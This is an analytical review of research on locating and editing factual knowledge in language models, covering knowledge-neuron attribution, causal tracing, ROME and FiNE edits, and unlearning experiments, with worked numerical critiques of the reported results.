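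Suppose that without a certain neuron the model gives relative weights of 3 to "Dublin", 6 to "the" and 1 to all other words together. The probability of "Dublin" is then 3/10. Suppose also that the neuron suppresses function words, reducing the weight of "the" from 6 to 1. The probability of "Dublin" rises to 3/5, so the neuron gets an attribution score of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is very high for one neuron. But the neuron would raise the probability of "Paris" in the same way after a question about France. It does not change the ratio between "Dublin" and "Paris", so a score that measured the change in that ratio would be zero.

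Such a score would exclude neurons that help any answer, but it would not show that the remaining neurons store the fact, because a neuron that passes on what an earlier layer has retrieved also favors Dublin over Paris. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly says that localisation can find the components where knowledge is easiest to decode or has the most causal influence, but that this does not explain the mechanism.

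### Dai's method in the last layer of GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, Peter Balogh argues that the score confuses influence with storage in practice. Balogh studied the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. He describes 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a routing group. Seven of them fire on most ordinary text. Another five nearly always fire together. They do so when the model's prediction is uncertain, and they push it towards words like "the" and "and". The remaining 15 mostly suppress wrong candidates or detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks.

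Balogh then scored the layer's neurons on 20 factual prompts, with answers such as Paris and Jupiter, and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing group, compared with 0.18 expected from a random draw. Balogh acknowledges that this baseline is too easy to beat, because routing neurons have a lot of influence by definition. The repetition across prompts is better evidence, since eight of the routing neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. Those eight account for at least 128 of the group's roughly 146 appearances, so the overlap comes mainly from a few neurons that score highly whatever the fact is.

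Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell clearly for only one. Balogh suggests that these neurons push the output towards function words, and that without them the answer that attention has already brought into the residual stream has more influence on the output. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, because changing a sign affects where drivers end up even though the sign does not contain the destination.

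In a separate experiment, Balogh looked for facts in the layer's other neurons by adding up their contributions on 160 factual prompts and checking which words the total favored. The correct answer was among the top ten words for only 18 prompts, mostly ones where the context leaves few options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". Paris came 6,092nd for the prompt about France, and none of the 15 capitals reached the top ten. This is fairly good evidence that the last layer of this model doesn't look up capitals.

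The zeroing result is harder to interpret, because a positive attribution score means that a neuron raises the answer's probability. Twenty such neurons might still lower it together, because their effects interact. Alternatively, Balogh may have ranked neurons by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. The lists would then include neurons that lower the answer's probability, which Dai and colleagues would have excluded. *Darkness Visible* does not specify the ranking method.

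The result also may not apply to the neurons that Dai and colleagues reported in BERT. Zeroing those neurons made the answer less likely, and facts with different relations shared almost none of them. A routing group like the one in GPT-2 would have produced much more sharing. The refining step would not have removed such a group, since a neuron that scores highly on every prompt also scores highly on every paraphrase. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

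The study's other limits are its size (20 prompts, one small model) and its focus on the last layer. Earlier work found that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers during recall. Balogh accepts this but argues that the last layer has a different role because it receives a nearly finished prediction. If so, the last layer is unlikely to store facts, and the result provides little evidence about the middle layers.

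### Shared between facts but not between wordings

Balogh found the same neurons for different facts, whereas Chen and colleagues found different neurons for the same fact. Both results could be true of the same model. Suppose every prompt yields 20 neurons, of which 7 are routing neurons that appear everywhere and 13 appear for that wording only. With nine paraphrases, the consistency score is

$$\frac{7}{7 + 9 \times 13} = \frac{7}{124} \approx 0.06$$

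which is below the threshold of 0.1. The fact would count as inconsistent even though more than a third of each set is identical, and that third would be the same for every other fact too.

The choice of layer probably explains much of the contrast. Balogh scored only the layer that contains the routing group and found no comparable group in the other 11. Chen and colleagues scored neurons throughout the model, so 27 neurons in one layer matter less. The cut-off rule could also contribute. A fixed top 20 always returns 20 neurons, even if the last few have little effect. Dai and colleagues set the cut-off relative to the highest score, so one very influential routing neuron would raise the threshold for all the others.

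Differences between models are another possibility. Balogh predicts that deeper models have a routing group in their last layer but did not test any. Chen and colleagues found more overlap between paraphrases in their GPT-2 model than in their Llama models, which would be expected if routing neurons supplied more of the overlap in GPT-2. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. One could check whether the neurons that recur across a fact's paraphrases also recur for unrelated facts. If they do, even the "consistent" facts may get their scores from neurons that have nothing to do with them.

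### The same method finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai's procedure, including the refining step, to grammar. Their main example uses pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". With the word before "horses" blanked out, BERT has to predict "those" rather than "that", much as it has to predict the right city in a question about capitals. They put each of 283 combinations of such a word and a noun into 1,000 sentences.

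The procedure identified two neurons, one in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those" and one in layer 10 for most combinations with "this" or "that". Zeroing the layer 9 neuron made plural words less likely, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but appears more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues therefore infer that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

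Niu and colleagues found that, by their measures, the grammar neurons look much like the ones for facts. Both kinds are mostly in BERT's top layers, and the scores agree across prompts to a similar degree. Yet zeroing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

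The conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The procedure returns a few neurons even for grammar prompts, which involve no fact, so finding a neuron this way does not show that it stores a fact. This does not discredit the method, because prompts about grammar should lead to neurons that matter for grammar.

Niu and colleagues list five neurons for the choice of "himself" in GPT-2, four of them in the last layer. Three of those four (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also among the eight that Balogh found for almost every factual prompt. The two papers used different prompts, and these neurons scored highly whether the missing word was a pronoun or a capital city. This is probably the best evidence that the attribution score picks up general-purpose neurons, at least in the last layer of GPT-2.

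Niu and colleagues also tested whether editing a model's answer to one prompt changes its answers to other prompts about the same fact. They edited the model with ROME (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer and does not use attribution scores. In the symmetry test, they changed the model's answer to "The capital of Canada is" from Ottawa to Rome and checked whether Canada was now a more likely completion of "Rome is the capital of" than Italy. In the synonym test, they changed the model's answer for a person's field, say from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether "linguist" was now more likely than "philosopher" as a description of that person.

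In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the edits succeeded on the edited prompt in 96 to 100 percent of cases. They carried over to the reversed statement in only 24 to 34 percent of cases, and to the synonym in 52 to 58 percent.

The symmetry result is weaker evidence against key-value storage than it seems. A memory whose key matches requests for Canada's capital and whose value makes "Ottawa" more likely works in only one direction. Asking about Rome does not activate that key, and the model's existing association between Rome and Italy remains. The failure does show that the edit changed an association between words rather than something like a belief about Canada, but Dai and colleagues could accept that and still maintain that the association has a location. The synonym result is a bigger problem for them because the person's name, which should trigger the memory, stays the same, and only the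 form of the answer changes.

### Located neurons compared with random ones

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that individual facts cannot be localized. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each prompt four times, and applied Dai's method to all five versions in GPT-J, a left-to-right model. The method found an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt. Any two versions of a prompt shared 37.3 percent of their neurons according to the experiment section, but the figure for the same method in the introduction is 27.5 percent.

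An overlap of 37.3 or 27.5 percent seems much higher than the agreement Chen and colleagues reported, but most of the difference may come from how the two papers count. If the same 37.3 percent of neurons appear for all five wordings, the consistency score is about 0.11, and with 27.5 percent it is about 0.07. Both scores are close to the averages for GPT-2 and Llama 2. The score would be higher if different pairs of wordings share different neurons. Huang and colleagues treat the incomplete overlap as proof that the method is not faithful to the fact. But 37.3 percent of 15.3 neurons is nearly six, more than the two to five that Dai and colleagues were looking for.

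Their comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence against attribution scores. They changed the activations of the located neurons and of an equal number of random ones, and counted how often the answer's probability rose or fell.

| Change to the activations | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled: answer became more likely | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Zeroed: answer became less likely | 72.4% | 82.6% |

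Zeroing random neurons lowered the answer's probability more often than zeroing the located ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that raising and lowering activations cannot validate knowledge neurons. However, they report only the direction of each change, not its size. If a typical neuron helps the answer very slightly, random zeroing will usually lower the probability by a negligible amount. Counting directions would hide a difference in size like the one Dai and colleagues found between knowledge neurons and merely active ones. Still, zeroing the located neurons made the answer more likely in over a quarter of cases, which counts somewhat against the method.

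Huang and colleagues propose that capabilities such as mathematics have a location even if facts do not. They averaged neuron scores over a whole dataset rather than using a single prompt, and report an overlap of 96.42 percent on GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 school mathematics problems. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds capabilities in specific places, although in attention heads rather than neurons. The 96 percent overlap cannot be compared with the 37 percent for facts, because averaging over thousands of prompts removes most of the variation caused by wording, and nobody averaged over thousands of wordings of one fact. Facts might look much more stable if their scores were averaged in the same way.

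### How to check a method for locating facts

Two proposals address the missing comparison with other facts. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, describe a benchmark that measures how much more alike the results for one fact are than results in general. Let $S_{\text{same}}$ be the average overlap between three wordings of a fact and $S_{\text{all}}$ the overlap with results for the whole test set. Their measure is

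$$\mathrm{RSim} = \max\left(\frac{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{all}}}{1 - S_{\text{all}}},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose the same routing neurons make up a third of every set, so that any two prompts share 33 percent of their neurons, and two wordings of a fact share 37 percent. RSim is then (0.37 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.06, because nearly all the overlap between the two wordings comes from neurons that every prompt shares.

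The benchmark also avoids some problems with Chen and colleagues' prompts. The answer always comes at the end of the sentence, and Ju and colleagues kept only facts that Llama 2 7B could recall. A further test uses sentences of random words. A method that finds knowledge should give its neurons fairly even scores on these sentences, while one that responds to general-purpose neurons may not.

The paper gives no results for existing methods, and its measure alone could not show whether a fact's neurons are fixed or vary with the query. For the test, Ju and colleagues assume that facts have a location, and they require a good method to find it whatever the wording. If Chen and colleagues are right about query localization, even a perfectly accurate method would fail, so a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the assumption is false.

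In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) turn open questions into multiple-choice ones, compute attribution scores, and then correct for neurons that are common to many questions. They also remove neurons associated with generic tokens, such as the letters of the answer options. (This is a different Chen from the one behind query localization.) *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) compares the correction to TF-IDF, a weighting that search engines use to discount words found in most documents. In the standard form of that weighting, a neuron found for 19 of 20 prompts would get a weight of log(20/19), or 0.05, and a neuron found for only one would get log 20, or 3.0.

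This would remove most of Balogh's eight neurons. But discounting shared neurons produces more distinctive sets whether or not those sets store anything, so the distinctiveness is not evidence of storage. The paper's main finding is also about subject domains, for which it reports visible regions. That might help locate where a Llama model processes biology, but not where it stores a single fact such as the capital of Ireland.

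### The case for neurons as the unit

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that researchers still question whether interventions on knowledge neurons localize knowledge or work through more diffuse mechanisms. Those who use knowledge neurons can reply that a neuron is a natural unit to study because the architecture defines it. The non-linear function applies to each neuron separately, and each neuron has its own key and value vectors. Researchers can therefore agree on which neuron they mean, set it to zero and check a prediction about the effect, which is harder to do with knowledge distributed across the network.

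Some of the critics' results support this reply. The plural neuron that Niu and colleagues found has a recognizable function and affects words they did not use to find it. The entity cells in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* are also single neurons with predictable effects. Defenders can even accept that a fact has several sets of neurons, as *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) proposes, without giving up neurons as the unit.

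I think the reply justifies experimenting on neurons, but not assuming that the highest-scoring ones hold the fact.

A fact may depend on many neurons that each contribute a little. Niu and colleagues found that zeroing neurons had weaker effects in Llama 2 than in smaller models, and suggest that each neuron matters less as models grow. Suppose 500 neurons each add 0.001 to the probability of "Dublin" and one routing neuron adds 0.1. Dai and colleagues' cut-off, a fifth of the highest score, would be 0.02, so the method would return only the routing neuron.

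## Whether an edit made with one wording changes the answer to another

If a fact has a single location, changing the model there should change the answer to every wording of the question. Researchers can test this by editing a model with one wording and then asking the question in another. For "inconsistent" facts, whose paraphrases yield mostly different knowledge neurons, Chen and colleagues found that editing the neurons for one query seldom changed the answers to its paraphrases. By contrast, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a single feed-forward layer and changed the answer to almost every paraphrase. How far an edit spreads depends heavily on the editing method, so both results are weaker evidence about location than they seem.

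### How to score an edit

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores. Reliability is the share of edited queries that the model now answers as intended. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of those queries. Locality is the share of unrelated queries that the model answers the same way as before.

An edit that erases a fact has no new answer to test for, so Chen and colleagues measure how often the model still gives the old answer and subtract that share from 1. Higher scores are still better, and a reliability of 0.34 for erasure means that the model still gave the old answer 66 percent of the time.

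Chen and colleagues also measure perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They report the relative change on five random passages from Wikipedia, so a value of 1.05 means perplexity rose by 105 percent.

Finally, the paper averages the three scores, but this average is a poor measure of how well an erasure works. An erasure that does nothing scores 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33. One that ruins the model, changing every answer, scores 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67, which is higher than the average for any of the paper's edits to Llama 3. Some of the printed averages are also wrong. For one erasure in Llama 3, one table gives 0.49 and another gives the correct average, 0.42.

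### Erasing and replacing answers

Chen and colleagues changed the value vector $W_{l,p}$ of each knowledge neuron, where $l$ is the layer and $p$ the neuron's position in it:

$$W_{l,p} \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{to erase a fact} \\ W_{l,p} - \lambda_1 E(o) + \lambda_2 E(o') & \text{to update it} \end{cases}$$

$E(o)$ and $E(o')$ are the model's vectors for the old and the new answer, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 2. An update therefore makes the neuron write less of "Dublin" and more of, say, "Rome". They did this once with the neurons found for a single query and once with the union of the neurons found for all of a fact's queries. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with recalculated averages:

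| Edit | Neurons | Facts | Edited query | Paraphrases | Locality | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | one query | consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.47 | +4% |
| Erase | one query | inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | +5% |
| Erase | all queries | consistent | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.48 | +18% |
| Erase | all queries | inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | +105% |
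| Update | one query | consistent | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.46 | +7% |
| Update | one query | inconsistent | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.41 | +8% |
| Update | all queries | consistent | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.53 | +22% |
| Update | all queries | inconsistent | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.43 | +93% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing one query's neurons removed 34 percent of the answers to that query but only 4 percent of the answers to its paraphrases. For consistent facts, the edit affected both about equally. The results for GPT-2 were similar: 0.50 for the query and 0.09 for its paraphrases when facts were inconsistent, and 0.55 and 0.47 when they were consistent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases of an inconsistent fact depend on different neurons.

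However, about two thirds of the answers survived even on the query that Chen and colleagues had used to find the neurons. In most cases, then, the network can produce the answer without these neurons, perhaps because backup neurons take over or because many weaker neurons contribute to it.

The difference between the two kinds of fact is also not fully independent of the overlap scores. Erasing a neuron's value vector has the same effect as setting its activation to zero, and the attribution score already measures that effect one neuron at a time. Chen and colleagues first sorted facts by whether the same neurons scored highly for several paraphrases. They then removed one query's neurons and found that this harmed answers to the paraphrases less when the paraphrases shared few of those neurons. The erasure shows that the differences between single neurons persist when the whole set is removed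 at once, and that they are sometimes large enough to change the answer. But it does not independently confirm that the attribution score locates a fact.

*LACUNA* (2026), which describes a testbed for making models forget information, warns against circular tests. If researchers use one attribution method to define the true location of knowledge and then test another method against it, they measure only whether the two methods agree.

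When Chen and colleagues erased one query's neurons for an inconsistent fact in Llama 3, the model lost its answer to 4 percent of paraphrases and changed its answer to 10 percent of unrelated questions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second, a measure of locality, counts any changed answer, even where the model was only guessing. Still, they give no sign that the erasure affected paraphrases more than unrelated questions.

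Erasing the union of neurons removed 40 percent of the answers to paraphrases, but it also changed half of the answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that an inconsistent fact has no fixed set of neurons, because affecting it requires altering so many. But an edit that affects unrelated questions at least as often as the fact's own paraphrases damages the model generally, so it can't show that the union contains the fact. Erasing the union in GPT-2 was somewhat more selective, affecting 60 percent of paraphrases and 30 percent of unrelated questions, but it roughly tripled perplexity.

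The rise in perplexity is suspiciously large. The neuron sets for the nine paraphrases barely overlap, so their union has nearly nine times as many neurons as a single set. If each set separately raised perplexity by 5 percent, all nine together would raise it by about 55 percent ($1.05^9 \approx 1.55$), but the measured rise was 105 percent. The exact figure may not mean much because it comes from only five passages. But many of these neurons evidently matter for predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the attribution score often picks general-purpose neurons.

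The consistent facts provide some evidence that paraphrases share a core set of neurons. In Llama 3, most of the neurons for these facts were found for only one paraphrase, yet erasing one query's neurons affected the paraphrases as much as the query itself. The simplest explanation is that the minority of shared neurons has most of the effect. Some of those neurons may again be general-purpose, since the erasure also changed 17 percent of unrelated answers.

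The updates are harder to interpret because they mostly failed. When an update changed one query's neurons, the model gave the new answer to that query only 29 or 30 percent of the time. Since most updates failed even on their own wording, their failure on another wording shows little about where the fact is.

### Amplifying and suppressing five sets of neurons

In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues left the weights alone and raised or lowered the activations of certain neurons while the model answered a query. They compared five sets:

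- the query's own neurons
- the union of the neurons found for its paraphrases
- the intersection of the paraphrases' neurons
- the neurons found for more than one paraphrase
- random neurons, as many as in the query's own set

The effect was measured as the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. Editing the query's own neurons had a large effect for both consistent and inconsistent facts. For inconsistent facts, editing the other sets of neurons had considerably less effect, and editing the intersection had especially little. The effect fell off less for consistent facts.

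The query's own neurons have an advantage in this comparison because Chen and colleagues selected them for their effect on that query. The weak result for the intersection is also unsurprising, because if a fact's paraphrases share almost no neurons, the intersection of eight sets will usually contain few or no neurons to change.

The most informative comparison is with the union, which had less influence on the answer than the query's own set despite containing many more neurons. This supports the claim that different wordings rely most on different neurons, but not the claim that the paraphrases' neurons hold another copy of the fact, because Chen and colleagues did not disable the query's own neurons while activating the others.

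### Choosing neurons that score well for every wording

Chen and colleagues also propose a better way to choose neurons for editing. Let $\mu_{lp}$ be the average activation score of neuron $p$ in layer $l$ over all of a fact's queries, and $\sigma_{lp}$ the standard deviation of those scores. Their consistency-aware score is

$$CAS_{lp} = \beta_1 \mu_{lp} - \beta_2 \sigma_{lp}$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.7$ and $\beta_2 = 0.3$. Suppose one neuron scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on three queries. Its mean is 0.37 and its standard deviation 0.38, which gives about 0.14. A neuron that scores 0.4 on all three gets 0.28. Their means are nearly equal, but the steadier neuron scores twice as high. Chen and colleagues edit every neuron whose score exceeds 0.3 times the highest.

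Using these neurons to erase inconsistent facts in Llama 3 scored 0.34 on the edited query and 0.30 on paraphrases, with a locality of 0.88 and a 9 percent rise in perplexity. Using them to update the facts scored 0.29 on both, so most updates still failed. Chen and colleagues also edited 100 facts in Llama 3 one after another. The score on paraphrases averaged 0.41 over five runs, compared with 0.08 for edits based on one query's neurons.

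Chen and colleagues regard the improvement as support for query localization, but I think it supports a shared core at least as well. The formula gives higher scores to neurons that matter for every wording, much as Dai and colleagues' refining step did. If an inconsistent fact had no such neurons, the formula should have found no useful neurons. But removing the neurons it found affected the paraphrases as much as removing one query's neurons did for a consistent fact.

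The selected sets might still include neurons that serve only one wording. In the example, the cut-off would be 0.3 × 0.28, or 0.08, so the uneven neuron would pass too. This is less likely when a fact has more wordings. A neuron that scores 0.9 on one query and 0.1 on eight others gets only about 0.06. Chen and colleagues could settle this by reporting how many wordings each selected neuron serves. They also appear to have tested the edits on the same paraphrases they used to choose the neurons, so the scores may overstate how well the edits work with a new wording.

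### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng and colleagues approached the problem differently. They first looked for the layers and token positions that matter for recalling a fact, using a kind of activation patching called causal tracing. It requires three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the internal activations.
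2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually fails to give the right answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

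From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recognise the subject and write its properties into the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Their fixed location is therefore a token position and a range of layers, which is much broader than a few neurons.

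To test the hypothesis, they devised ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Niu and colleagues later used in their tests. ROME treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the list of all the layer's neuron activations, and the value is the layer's output $Wk$. A key is therefore a pattern across thousands of neurons, which differs from the view that each neuron is a separate memory.

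The edit has three steps. Meng and colleagues first compute a key $k_*$ for the subject by recording the activations at its last token and averaging them over 50 short random texts placed before it. They then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it at that position. The search also tries to keep the model's general description of the subject the same. Finally, they change the matrix so that the key produces the new value, while disturbing other stored values as little as possible:

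$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$C$ describes which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the layer's output changes by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix and the keys have length 1, the fraction is the cosine similarity between the two keys. A paraphrase whose key has a similarity of 0.9 to $k_*$ receives 90 percent of the change, and a subject whose key is at right angles to $k_*$ receives none.

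Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements with two paraphrases for each. They counted a paraphrase as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, 96.4 percent of paraphrases succeeded after the edit, compared with 24.7 percent before it. In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, the success rate rose from 18.6 percent to 99.1 percent.

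These figures are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who required the new answer to be the model's top prediction. The edit looks less successful when measured by probability. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but by 62.7 points on paraphrases. Editing the neurons found by Dai's method in GPT-2 XL still did much worse on the same test, succeeding on only 28.0 percent of paraphrases, barely more than with no edit. It also failed on the original prompts, with a success rate of 28.7 percent.

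### Why ROME reaches paraphrases

Much of ROME's success with paraphrases follows from where in the sentence it intervenes, so this success is weaker evidence than it seems for a single location used by all wordings.

In a GPT-style model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Ireland" produces the same key in "Ireland has its capital in" and "Ireland's seat of government is", and the edit changes the layer's output at that token in exactly the same way. Different text before the subject may change the key, but ROME allows for this by averaging its key over random texts. The paraphrases in CounterFact keep the exact wording of the subject. An edit triggered by the subject's name will therefore reach most paraphrases, wherever the model originally stored the fact.

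For the same reason, the edit can affect questions about other properties of the subject. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to name Los Angeles rather than Tokyo as the next Olympic host city. After edits with ROME or a related method, the model also names Los Angeles as the previous host city. In the paper's tests on Llama 3 8B, only 41.9 percent of answers about a subject's other properties stayed the same after a ROME edit.

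Meng and colleagues could not have detected this problem with their tests, because they checked for side effects by changing the subject and keeping the relation. For example, after editing one scientist's field of work, they asked about another scientist's field. ROME did well on this test. So its edits are specific to the subject but not to the fact, and it succeeds on paraphrases partly because it changes too much.

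ROME also doesn't support the idea that a fact is stored in a few neurons, because its rank-one change generally alters the value vectors of all the neurons in the layer, each by a different amount. Pan and colleagues count between 45 and 67 million changed parameters per edit in the models they tested.

A successful ROME edit is compatible with the query-localization claim. Even if a model had a separate copy of "Dublin" for each wording, a strong signal for "Rome" at the subject's position could override all of them, because attention would carry that signal to the end of the prompt whatever the wording.

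### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues found that, on average over many facts, edits generalized best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, much as causal tracing had suggested. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, traced each one, and edited it separately in several of the model's 28 layers.

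They measured an edit's success by the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. If an edit raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For tracing, they measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs of a layer and its neighbours.

In layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still worked.

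This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other measures of success. For paraphrases, where success varied more, the layer explained 27.9 percent of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3 percent. Most of the variation in whether an edit carries over to another wording remains unexplained.

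Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts by lowering the probability of the correct answer, because knowing a fact's location might be more useful for removing it than for overwriting it. Causal tracing still did little to predict how well the edits worked. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 85.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and tracing added at most 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain from tracing in any variant they tried was 3.2 points, in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as causal tracing.

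Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. This could also happen if recall takes several steps and an edit to one step changes the result of another. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where the model carries information about a fact without showing where an intervention can change the answer.

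### Editing individual neurons, including random ones

Pan and colleagues blame the side effects of ROME on imprecise location and propose editing individual neurons instead. Their method, called FiNE, scores neuron $i$ in layer $l$ for each token $t$ of the current answer:

$$c_{(i,l,t)} = q^l_i \cdot (W_u W^l_{out})_{t,i}$$

Here $q^l_i$ is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt. The second factor is how much the neuron's value vector directly raises the score of token $t$, since $W_u$ converts the residual stream into vocabulary scores. A neuron therefore ranks highly if it is active and directly raises the answer's score. Unlike an attribution score, this score excludes the neuron's effects through later layers.

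FiNE selects the highest-ranked neurons, about 20 per fact, but leaves out the last few layers because changing them damages the model's fluency. It then uses training to find a vector to add to each neuron's value vector so that the model gives the new answer. Pan and colleagues also applied this training to neurons found by Dai's method and to random neurons. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B in percent:

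| Edit | Edited query | Subject under another name | Subject's other properties unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 23.1 | – |
| Dai's neurons, Dai's update | 17.1 | 18.1 | 82.6 |
| Dai's neurons, FiNE's update | 61.9 | 55.8 | 84.0 |
| Random neurons, FiNE's update | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |
| FiNE's neurons, FiNE's update | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |

Edits to random neurons always succeeded on the original query, and in 79.0 percent of cases they carried over when the question used another name for the subject. Random neurons are very unlikely to be where the model had stored the fact, so an edit can succeed, and even generalize, when it is made somewhere other than where the fact was stored.

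Editing the neurons FiNE chose, rather than random ones, still raised the score for other names by 10.6 points in Llama 3, 15.9 in Llama 2 and 29.8 in GPT-J. This advantage is better evidence about location than the high success rate is. It shows that editing the selected neurons changes the answer more effectively, but not necessarily that they store the fact. FiNE selects neurons that promote the answer, and most are in higher layers, so they may only express what earlier layers have retrieved.

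The results for Dai's neurons help explain the low update scores of Chen and colleagues. With the original update, which adds and subtracts word vectors, the edited model gave the intended answer less often than the unedited one. The trained update raised success on the same kind of neurons from 17.1 to 61.9 percent, so much of the earlier failure came from the method of changing the neurons. Even with this update, Dai's neurons did worse than random ones, although the two tests may have used different numbers of neurons.

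None of these tests reworded the relation, so they don't show whether FiNE's edits carry over to paraphrases like those of Chen and colleagues. *Precise Localization of Memories* also doesn't establish whether the edits affect other subjects, because almost all of its locality questions are about the same subject as the edit. One edit changes an actress's citizenship from India to Terengganu by altering neurons that promote words like "India", "Indian" and "Delhi". If those neurons are also active for other people from India, the edit might change answers about those people too.

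### Forgetting from a known location

In all these experiments, nobody knows where the model stored the facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They studied unlearning, which means training a model to forget certain information without retraining it from scratch.

The researchers used questions and answers about fictitious authors, so the models could not have known the facts beforehand. First they trained a model on 90 percent of the 4,000 question-answer pairs. Then they taught it the other 10 percent while allowing changes to only a tenth of its value vectors, chosen at random, so anything it learned in this second stage had to come from changes to those vectors. Finally, they made the model forget that 10 percent, either by changing the same vectors or by changing an equal number of others.

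Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between changing the right vectors and changing the wrong ones. If location matters for forgetting, changing the right vectors should remove the new facts with less harm to the rest. They tried four unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, with five random repetitions each, and the lowest p-value was 0.31. Five repetitions could miss a small difference, but the average scores were also very close, and changing the wrong vectors sometimes worked slightly better.

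A separate test compared changing value vectors chosen by three existing methods with changing randomly chosen ones. The random choices gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining information in both models.

In the controlled experiment, about 46,000 value vectors, a tenth of those in Llama 3.1 8B, together learned 400 question-answer pairs. That is a fairly broad location, and facts stored in four neurons each might behave differently. The restricted training is also artificial, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because ordinary training can change all the parameters.

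Lee and colleagues infer that effective unlearning does not require changing one fixed set of parameters. That seems right if unlearning means that the model stops giving the answers. But when they left the vectors that had learned the facts unchanged and modified only the others, the model learned to counteract the effect of the unchanged vectors.

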